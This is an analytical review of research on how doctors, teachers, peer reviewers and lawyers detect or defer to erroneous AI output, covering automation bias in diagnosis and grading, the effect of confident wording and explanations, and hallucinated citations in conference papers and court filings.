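Unlike a translator, who can check a doubtful sentence against the original, a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis has to re-examine the patient's symptoms, images and test results and reach a judgment that other doctors might dispute. Researchers have tested how well doctors do this by giving them wrong advice, ranging from a bare number to several paragraphs of reasoning.

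### Wrong grades on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with help from what the researchers presented as an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images on which 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The system suggested the correct grade for the first ten images, which served as training, and a wrong grade for 12 of the next 40.

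| Radiologists | Number | Graded correctly after a correct suggestion | Graded correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. The release also shows that the interface could display a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. Apart from that, the error was only a number, so a wrong suggestion doesn't need fluent wording to mislead a specialist.

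A radiologist who gave a wrong grade after a correct suggestion must have rejected good advice. The inexperienced group did this about 20% of the time, which is their false-alarm rate. They also gave the right grade about 20% of the time after a wrong suggestion. That is a minimum for their detection rate, because they may have rejected other wrong suggestions and then chosen a different wrong grade. With these minimums, d′ is about 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced.

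Each radiologist saw the correct and the wrong suggestions on different images. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were also harder to grade, part of the drop came from that difficulty rather than from the AI.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, avoided this problem by giving every case both a right and a wrong version. They used 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote as text reports and two radiologists checked. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short statement interpreting it. Each of the 20 participants, all radiologists in training, saw about half the cases with a wrong estimate. For any given case, half the participants saw the right version and half saw the wrong one.

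The ten early-stage trainees recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25 judgments) to 48% (12 of 25). The ten advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

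The advanced trainees may have resisted the wrong estimates so well partly because the errors were crude. Every wrong estimate was 33 to 80 percentage points off and fell in a different risk band from the right one. The advanced trainees' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. With errors this large, their scores could stay near the maximum even if they later lost some of their skill.

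The early-stage trainees also had less confidence in the wrong estimates (median 3) than in the right ones (median 4). They seem to have somewhat sensed that something was off, but often followed the AI anyway. That looks more like deference or uncertainty than a complete failure to notice, although the researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons.

### Flawed recommendations in Pakistan

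*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a written recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each, alongside conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received a set in which three of the six contained deliberate errors.

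*Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), one of the trial's two public registrations, says the language model generated the flawed information. The other, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also from the university, describes the flaws as "subtle yet clinically significant errors that should be identifiable by trained doctors". Neither registration defines "clinically significant" or gives an example of an error.

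The description leaves a lot open, as an invented case shows. Suppose a woman becomes suddenly breathless after a long flight and has a swollen calf, which suggests a blood clot in the lung, but the assistant wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and recommends antibiotics. The error is clinically significant either way because it delays treatment for a condition that can kill, but whether it is subtle depends on the rest of the case. If she also has a cough and a slight fever, pneumonia is a reasonable suspicion. If she has neither and her chest X-ray is clear, most doctors would question the diagnosis.

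Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their top diagnosis and their proposed next steps. The group with unmodified advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

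These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups received correct advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases with flawed advice, the loss there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been closer to 40 points.

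The fall from 80% to 20% in the mammography experiment counts only the images with wrong suggestions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14-point fall from written recommendations. Averaged over all 40 images, the wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced radiologists' scores by about 18 points and the very experienced radiologists' scores by about 11. On this rough comparison, the written recommendations lowered scores about as much as the bare grades did, but the tasks and scoring were too different to show whether fluent text made any difference.

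### Misled, or merely without help?

The Pakistani trial had no group working without AI, which makes the 14-point loss hard to interpret. Suppose doctors would score 65% on a case by themselves and 85% with correct advice. A doctor who spots a wrong recommendation, ignores it and works alone would score 20 points less on that case than the comparison group, without having been misled. If this happened in three of six cases, the group's average would fall by ten points. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice.

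*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, grades a finding as only a "signal" if it comes from a trial without the comparison group that the conclusion needs. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students that did have such a group. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones didn't significantly improve it over having no explanation. At least for novices, then, misleading explanations do harm beyond the loss of good advice.

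The best evidence on how practising doctors respond to wrong AI diagnoses comes from natural errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI suggested diagnoses during simulated consultations, but only some physicians were shown the suggestions. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) for those who didn't see it.

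So a large share of the physicians who appeared to make an error because of the AI would probably have made it anyway. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the true effect of seeing the suggestion could be anything from zero to well over 16 points. Without the second group, a researcher might have attributed the whole 56.9% to automation bias.

This overlap can also make the machine's errors more plausible. When a misleading case leads a doctor and a machine to the same wrong conclusion, the machine's answer matches what the doctor already suspects. When a researcher plants an error in a case with a clear diagnosis, the doctor may have no such suspicion. Natural and planted errors could therefore differ in how hard they are to spot, even if they are equally well written. The same caution applies to questions that researchers pick because the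 AI fails them.

### What the trials leave open about plausibility

The mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial show that some errors were plausible enough to get past trained doctors. Neither can show how much plausibility mattered, because the researchers didn't compare more and less plausible errors on the same case. Researchers could test this by writing several wrong recommendations for each case, having independent doctors rate how believable each one is, and randomly assigning them to participants.

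The advice was also wrong far more often than doctors would tolerate in ordinary use, in 30% of the main set of mammograms and half of the cases in Pakistan. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so these doctors may have been more alert than they would be at work.

People can accept many wrong recommendations even when an AI errs often. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, but they still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 1. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rates were probably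 slightly higher.

Whether an answer looks well supported may matter more. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then again with help from a language model. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. They did so 92% of the time if they judged that none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, but 35% of the time if they judged that at least one did. Physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, though, so the gap doesn't show that the citations caused them to change their answers.

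The researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences have since designed a trial of a possible remedy, registered in 2026 as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians use ChatGPT-5.1 with two added cues: information about its baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. General information about accuracy leaves the doctor to find the errors, but a colour that signals low confidence on the flawed cases would show the doctor where to look, much as the highlights did for translators. If the trial gives both cues to the same group, it won't be clear which one caused any improvement, or whether doctors became better at judging an unmarked recommendation.

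### Confident wording

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to change how an error is phrased without changing the error itself. Park and colleagues did this in their experiment on AI explanations of moral verdicts. The experiment didn't involve medicine, but it separated tone from error better than the available medical studies do.

They edited each explanation into one of three tones. The hedged version used words such as "might", "possibly" and "seems". The neutral version used "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version used "definitely", "obvious" and "it is evident that". They assigned the tone at random, independently of error type. Each participant saw only one explanation, so nobody could compare tones or guess the experiment's purpose from earlier items.

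Participants flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. This effect of tone was statistically significant and seemed strongest for omissions. Tone did not significantly affect how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or said they would trust it. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize explanations less.

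The percentages for tone don't show that confident errors are harder to tell from sound reasoning, because they seem to include explanations without errors. Participants flagged an average of 58% of the flawed explanations, or about 48% of all explanations if the sound ones are counted as a fourth group of equal size. The three percentages for tone average 46%, which fits only the second figure.

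This matters because a confident tone could make people less suspicious of every explanation, whether flawed or sound. Suppose participants flagged 61% of flawed and 18% of sound explanations in the hedged version, and 50% and 12% in the confident one. With three flawed explanations for every sound one, the overall rates would be about 50% and 40.5%, almost exactly what Park and colleagues found. Yet sensitivity (d′) would be about 1.2 in both versions. Readers can't tell from the published averages whether the confident tone reduced sensitivity or only made people less suspicious.

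Either effect would distort a study of skill loss in which the AI answers sounded more confident at one session than at another.

Tone may have a different effect on how people judge medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about five health problems, and found that it made little difference whether the tone was confident or tentative. But participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its answers, so the tentative versions may not have been tentative enough. The researchers also didn't test every combination of tone, accuracy and disclaimers, and no clinician checked which answers were accurate.

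The results vary much more depending on the error. The share of participants who disagreed that the wrong answer was accurate was 41.7% for both chest pain and headache, 71.3% for a child's fever, and 76.5% for heartburn.

Hedging has a different effect when it appears only where the AI is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which used a non-medical task, added hedges to exactly the 36 wrong turns in a conversation. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant. These hedges gave participants information that only the researchers had. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and hedging no longer had a significant effect on acceptance of either correct or wrong turns.

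### Longer explanations

An AI can support a wrong diagnosis with a persuasive argument as well as a confident tone. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, led by Orson Xu, that tested this with nearly 800 people and an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. Plain-language explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

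Physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if the answer included an explanation. Repeated tests of diagnostic skill should therefore show the AI's answer at the same point each time.

A long explanation doesn't always make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. They used 20 real cases with scans and kept the errors GPT-4 made on its own.

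| GPT-4's output | Average length | Wrong diagnoses out of 20 | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 5 | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 209 words | 7 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 189 words | 4 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. For the ranked list, the figures refer to the top diagnosis. Radiologists gave that diagnosis far more often than they gave the assistant's wrong answer in the other two formats, even though the list contained four alternatives. The step-by-step version was three times as long as the bare answer, but radiologists gave the assistant's wrong answer about as often with either one.

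However, GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format. The ranked list may have contained more believable mistakes, or mistakes that radiologists would have made without help. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage in overall accuracy. That restriction also removed the cases in which the AI's help made the largest difference.

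## Wrong grades: the size and direction of the error

An error in a grade has a measurable size and a direction. If a piece of work deserves 8 out of 10 and an AI gives it 5, the grade is three points too harsh. A researcher can change either the size or the direction without changing the other. Errors in diagnosis are harder to measure. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia when the patient has a blood clot in the lung, it is hard to say how far the diagnosis is from the correct one.

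### Errors of two, three and four points

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI system that grades teaching videos for a particular kind of learner, such as a seventh-grader who has never heard of chromosomes. It scores each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives its reasons. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos by themselves on the same qualities. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but did not mention having altered some of its scores.

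The researchers changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points. They kept 26 of these for the analysis, 17 lowered and nine raised. They dropped the other eight because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

An expert counted as detecting an altered score if they rated their agreement with it 1 or 2. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also gave these low ratings to 10% of the scores that the researchers counted as correct. With that false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.7 for two-point errors, 1.05 for three-point errors and 1.4 for four-point errors. Doubling the size of the error nearly doubled the detection rate, much as the change from minor to major falsehoods did in the Napoleon experiment.

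The experts missed most of the two-point errors, even though two points is half the length of the scale. One reason is that the experts disagreed with each other. Their first scores for the same item had a standard deviation of about one point, so an altered score that was two points off might be only one point away from a particular expert's own score. Research on advice-taking reviewed by Schultze (2015) also suggests that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate.

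The three error sizes are only approximate, because Dong and colleagues measured each error from the AI's original score, which could be wrong and was about 0.4 points too generous on average. If the AI gave a 5 where 4 was right and the researchers lowered it to 3, the error counted as two points, but the new score was only one point too low. On a scale from 1 to 5, a four-point error is also possible only where the AI had originally given the lowest or highest score. Those cases may have been clear-cut, and so easier for experts to judge whatever the size of the error.

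The paper also describes how the researchers altered the scores, but not whether they rewrote the AI's reasons to match. If they didn't, an expert could have caught some errors by noticing warm praise next to a score of 1.

### What an area under the curve of 0.77 means

Dong and colleagues emphasise an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77. This means that a randomly chosen agreement rating for an altered score is lower than a randomly chosen one for a correct score about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

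The AUC of 0.77 uses the whole range of agreement ratings, so it doesn't depend on the decision to count only ratings of 1 and 2 as detection. It is not the share of errors the experts caught, which was 44% overall. If the impressions of wrongness follow the usual bell curves, this AUC corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, close to the 1.13 calculated from the overall detection and false-alarm rates.

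The experts rarely changed their own scores, whatever they thought of the AI's. They revised them in 21% of cases where the AI's score had been altered and 17% of cases where it was correct. The paper concludes that experts often recognise a bad AI score without revising their own. But an expert who has already given a sensible score and thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change their own score, so an unchanged score in this design doesn't show that the expert missed the error.

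The errors that experts failed to flag also rarely made their scores worse. Of the revisions experts made after seeing an altered AI score, only 17% moved towards that score and away from the right answer. These revisions made up under 4% of all the experts' scores on the altered items, probably because the experts had to commit to a score before seeing the AI's.

The screening made the test easier than real checking would be. In one video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. An AI that wrongly praised this video's accuracy would probably have fooled them, but the researchers excluded errors that required such knowledge to spot.

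### The same grade, too harsh or too lenient

The experts in Taiwan could rely on their own scores. In a much larger experiment, teachers started from somebody else's grade and had to decide whether to correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise in the teacher's subject, with a grade of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and a list stated whether each was correct.

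The 5 was three points too harsh when four answers were correct, because the fair grade was 8, and three points too lenient when only one was correct, because the fair grade was 2. The researchers told a random selection of teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

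| Error in the grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining gap 22% larger. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, compared with a gap of 1.38 in the colleague group. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%.

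When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. But the confidence interval is wide enough to include the 0.30 found for harsh grades, so this result alone doesn't rule out an equally large effect. The evidence that the label's effect differs between harsh and lenient grades comes from a combined analysis, in which Goulas and colleagues report a statistically significant difference. The trial's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes the comparison between human and AI graders but doesn't mention harsh and lenient versions.

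Most of the gap was unrelated to AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still gave grades 1.4 points away from the answer they could have worked out by counting.

Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, attributes the effect to people taking an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because it comes from questions that teachers answered after grading, when those who had let a grade stand had a reason to speak well of the grader. The paper also describes the answers inconsistently. It states that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, but also that the AI label was associated with higher perceived competence in the harsh version.

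### Errors in one direction

People don't always let overly harsh scores through. In *EduPanel*, the experts did catch fewer of the scores that were too low (40%) than too high (51%), but only nine scores had been raised. The AI's original scores were also somewhat generous, so lowering a score may have left it closer to the truth than raising it by the same amount.

Lie detection shows the opposite pattern. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people written statements, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. When the AI judged a statement to be a lie, people's verdicts were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI's. When it judged a statement to be true, their verdicts were only about 5 points closer to the lie end. People whose AI was right 89% of the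 time still told lies from truths less well than the AI did alone. They resisted accusations because they were reluctant to call people liars, not because they were good at finding the AI's mistakes.

The direction of an error also matters when nobody planted it. A software glitch in Allegheny County in the United States gave child-welfare workers wrong risk scores for some of the calls they assessed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that when the displayed score was between 11 and 15 out of 20, workers sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the score was too low, compared with about 30% if it was correct or too high. Workers clearly compensated for scores that were too low, but they clearly compensated for scores that were too high only in the highest-risk group. They could hear the call and read the family's records, so they may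 have responded to a worrying case without noticing anything wrong with its score.

About a tenth of the sentences recommended to judges in Maryland contained calculation mistakes made by people. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) found that, for violent offences, judges followed recommendations that were too low by mistake more than those that were too high.

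Two errors of equal size but opposite direction can produce different results, and which one people correct more readily depends on the task. A test with errors in only one direction measures only how people handle that direction. It also can't distinguish a change in people's skill at spotting errors from a change in how generously they grade.

Suppose an AI gives a 5 to two pieces of work, one that deserves an 8 and one that deserves a 2. A teacher corrects each grade only halfway, to 6.5 and 3.5, so both are still 1.5 points off. A year later, the teacher has become one point more generous to everyone and gives 7.5 and 4.5. If the test included only AI grades that were too harsh, the teacher's error would shrink to 0.5 points, and the teacher would seem to have become more skilled. If it included only AI grades that were too lenient, the error would grow to 2.5 points, which would look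 like deskilling. Including both kinds and reporting them separately would show that the teacher had become more generous.

The Greek results are also hard to interpret because teachers tended to raise grades in both versions. As the online magazine Silicon Canals points out, this brought the grades closer to a fair 8 but further from a fair 2. The larger gap for lenient grades therefore doesn't prove that lenient errors are harder to spot. Some teachers may also have disagreed with the "fair" grade, since several commented that a grade should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a child's situation at home.

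### Detection or deference?

The Greek experiment mainly measures deference. To isolate the label's effect, Goulas and colleagues made the right grade easy to work out, and they describe their estimates as capturing "source-based deference". Both groups saw the same work with the same error, so a general inability to mark the work can't explain the AI label's effect.

A teacher who defers to the AI may notice a wrong grade and let it stand, or may trust the AI enough not to look closely at the list and so never notice the error. The researchers recorded the final grade but didn't ask whether teachers thought the original one was wrong.

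The averages don't settle it either. A gap of 1.58 points could arise if 53% of teachers kept the harsh 5 and the rest corrected it fully to 8, or if every teacher noticed the error but raised the grade only to about 6.4. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, similarly argues that disagreement with the AI in an earlier experiment couldn't show whether people had adjusted its answer or accepted it unless they saw a clear reason not to. He adds that relying on advice isn't necessarily a bias if people have good grounds to think the adviser is usually right.

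Grading from a list of correct and incorrect answers requires little of the skill that research on skill loss needs to test, because a teacher who could no longer mark an essay could still count correct answers. For harsh grades, the AI label had a clear effect among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly but not among the others, although the difference between the two groups is uncertain. If confident users of technology also use AI more, researchers who compare heavy and light users on harsh AI grades could mistake deference to the AI for lost skill.

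The experiment also included no correct grades, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), a trial registered by the same team, could come closer to measuring detection. For each exercise, teachers see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with a short explanation, and the researchers vary whether some of the AI grades are right. The trial could provide an unaided baseline and a false-alarm rate. Asking teachers directly whether the suggested grade is wrong would also help distinguish an error they missed from one they let stand.

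## Invented and misused citations

The teachers in Greece could work out the right grade by counting the correct answers in front of them, but a reader who doubts a citation usually has nothing on the page to check it against. An invented reference can combine believable authors, a sensible title and plausible page numbers with a real journal. Rereading it won't show whether the work exists, but searching for the title often will, within a minute.

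### What a reader can tell without looking it up

Readers can spot some invented references without a search. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists several that still have a placeholder such as "Firstname Lastname" instead of the author's name. They work for GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, and NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference. Another reference on their list credits a system for predicting clicks to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, with the year and conference of their paper introducing the Adam method. Many specialists would notice, because that method is very widely used for training neural networks.

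Other clues, such as a missing link, can mislead readers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which 18% of fabricated citations had a link, compared with 5% of real ones. Flagging every citation without a link would have caught 82% of the fabricated ones but also flagged 95% of the real ones, which is worse than guessing.

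Showing that a work doesn't exist can take much longer than a minute. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) searched Google Scholar for the full author list and then the full title, and repeated the searches in other databases. If they still found nothing, they looked through the cited journal issue.

Some genuine works are also hard to find. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to check 2.2 million references in papers from AI and computer-security conferences. It flagged 2,530 of them, which 16 people then spent about a month checking by hand. Just over half were valid, and 739 were untraceable or had seriously wrong details. A test of error spotting should avoid genuine works this obscure, because a careful checker could reasonably flag them.

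### Four kinds of faulty citation

The cited work may be wholly invented. One NeurIPS paper cited "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras" and gave a 2023 signal-processing conference as the source. The title's wording suits the field, but the conference proceedings contain no such paper. To discover this, a reader has to search for the title and then look through the proceedings.

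A citation may give the wrong details for a real work. Another NeurIPS paper cited *MuSR*, a real paper on reasoning in language models, but left out two of its authors, added a different one, and gave the wrong conference and year. A search for the title finds the paper, so the reader has to check every detail against the publisher's record. Such errors can appear even when the author started with a correct list. Science News Explores' *Don’t trust AI for help with citations, science-fair judges warn* describes a chatbot that added bogus details to real references when asked only to format them. Researchers disagree about what to call these errors. GPTZero lists the *MuSR* reference as a hallucination, while Linardon and colleagues count a reference as genuine if its title and authors closely match a real work.

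A real work may not support the claim attached to it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit, Leiske v. Kidd, in which a lawyer had used AI to revise a brief. After the other side complained of fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the same false descriptions of the cases. Looking up the cases to confirm that they exist would not reveal this kind of mistake. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends reading the cited case carefully to catch it. A case may also have supported the claim until a higher court overturned the decision. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision.

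A real quotation may mislead if the writer removes its context. Suppose an AI quotes "the landlord had no duty to repair the stairs" as a judge's view, when the judge was summarising the landlord's argument before rejecting it. A search of the judgment would find those words, so the reader has to read the surrounding paragraphs to discover the error. An invented quotation is easier to expose, because the same search finds nothing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on reality.

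Misused citations are better than invented ones for testing professional skill. Almost anyone can check whether a source exists by searching for its title or comparing its list of authors, but judging whether a case supports a legal argument takes legal knowledge. Misused citations may also matter more in practice. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes real citations that don't support the claim as more prevalent than non-existent ones and harder to detect.

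### Reviewers who were told to look

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. It listed 100 faulty references from 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the conference's board said it had instructed the 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations.

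*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 100 references by their most obvious fault. Of these, 66 were wholly invented and 27 mixed real and false details. Four gave a real paper's identifier with a different title and authors. Clicking the identifier opens a real paper, which could reassure a reader who doesn't compare the titles. Ansari also rated how hard each type is to detect, from "trivial" to "very hard", but these ratings are one person's judgment, not measurements of what readers notice.

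The references that Ansari considers trivial to detect are the most informative about the reviewers. At least five of the 100 contained unfilled placeholders in the author's name or the paper's identifier. Machine learning experts would recognize that "Firstname Lastname" is wrong, so they probably either didn't read the reference list closely or thought the fault too minor to report. The board said that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

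Reviewers' own accounts also suggest that few check references closely. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, including 30 reviewers. Of the reviewers, 76.7% said they did not thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Of all respondents, 91.5% thought that authors were mainly responsible for getting citations right. The sample was small, and the true share of reviewers who check could be even lower because people may exaggerate how careful they are.

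Other conferences have published invented references too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, about half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

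Such counts depend heavily on how researchers check. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) initially reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. Extracting the references again from the papers' source files reduced the figure to about 0.14%.

### Fake cases in court

The most widely used count of court incidents comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had 100 entries by late October, including some where AI use is only suspected. About 18% of the entries involve lawyers or law firms.

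Masnick (2026) reported in June that lawyers for an American campaign group, caught citing fake cases, had submitted a corrected brief that contained more of them. A lack of legal knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because lawyers know how to look up a case.

Charlotin's count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. With more than five weeks left in the fourth quarter, he had recorded 117. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. The count would also fall if people checked citations more carefully before filing, or if judges and opposing lawyers missed more of the fakes.

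### Why these counts are not detection rates

A detection rate depends on both the errors people caught and those they missed. If NeurIPS reviewers missed 100 invented references, catching 900 others would make their detection rate 90%, while catching ten would make it about 9%. GPTZero's list includes only references that the reviewers missed, so it can't be used alone to calculate the rate. The court database mostly leaves out fake citations that courts missed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger.

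| Count | Errors it includes | Errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 references in NeurIPS 2025 papers | Those that reviewers let through and GPTZero confirmed | Those that reviewers caught or GPTZero missed |
| 2,334 court cases | Those that a court addressed | Those that lawyers removed before filing or nobody noticed |

Conference organisers catch some invented references before publication. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) uses 957 references that organisers had flagged as fabricated. They came from 647 rejected submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, and 41 to a conference that the paper doesn't name. Adding these to the NeurIPS list wouldn't produce a detection rate, because the papers, reviewers and methods of checking differed.

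Zhao and colleagues came closer by following the same papers over time. They traced 2,241 biology preprints, papers posted online before journal review, to their published versions. About 85% of the non-existent references were still there, so authors, reviewers and editors had removed at most about 15%. Some of these may have disappeared without anyone spotting them, for example because an author cut a paragraph. The study also left out papers that journals rejected, some of them perhaps because of their references.

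Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint site, got past its moderators. But systematically checking reference lists isn't part of the moderators' job, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they can spot a fake.

### Few controlled tests

A controlled study with a known mixture of real and invented references could measure how well people tell them apart, which these counts can't. Such studies of students, librarians, reviewers or lawyers seem to be rare, if any exist. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors, and none of them involves judging whether references are real. One measures sensitivity, but with a chatbot's answers to quiz questions.

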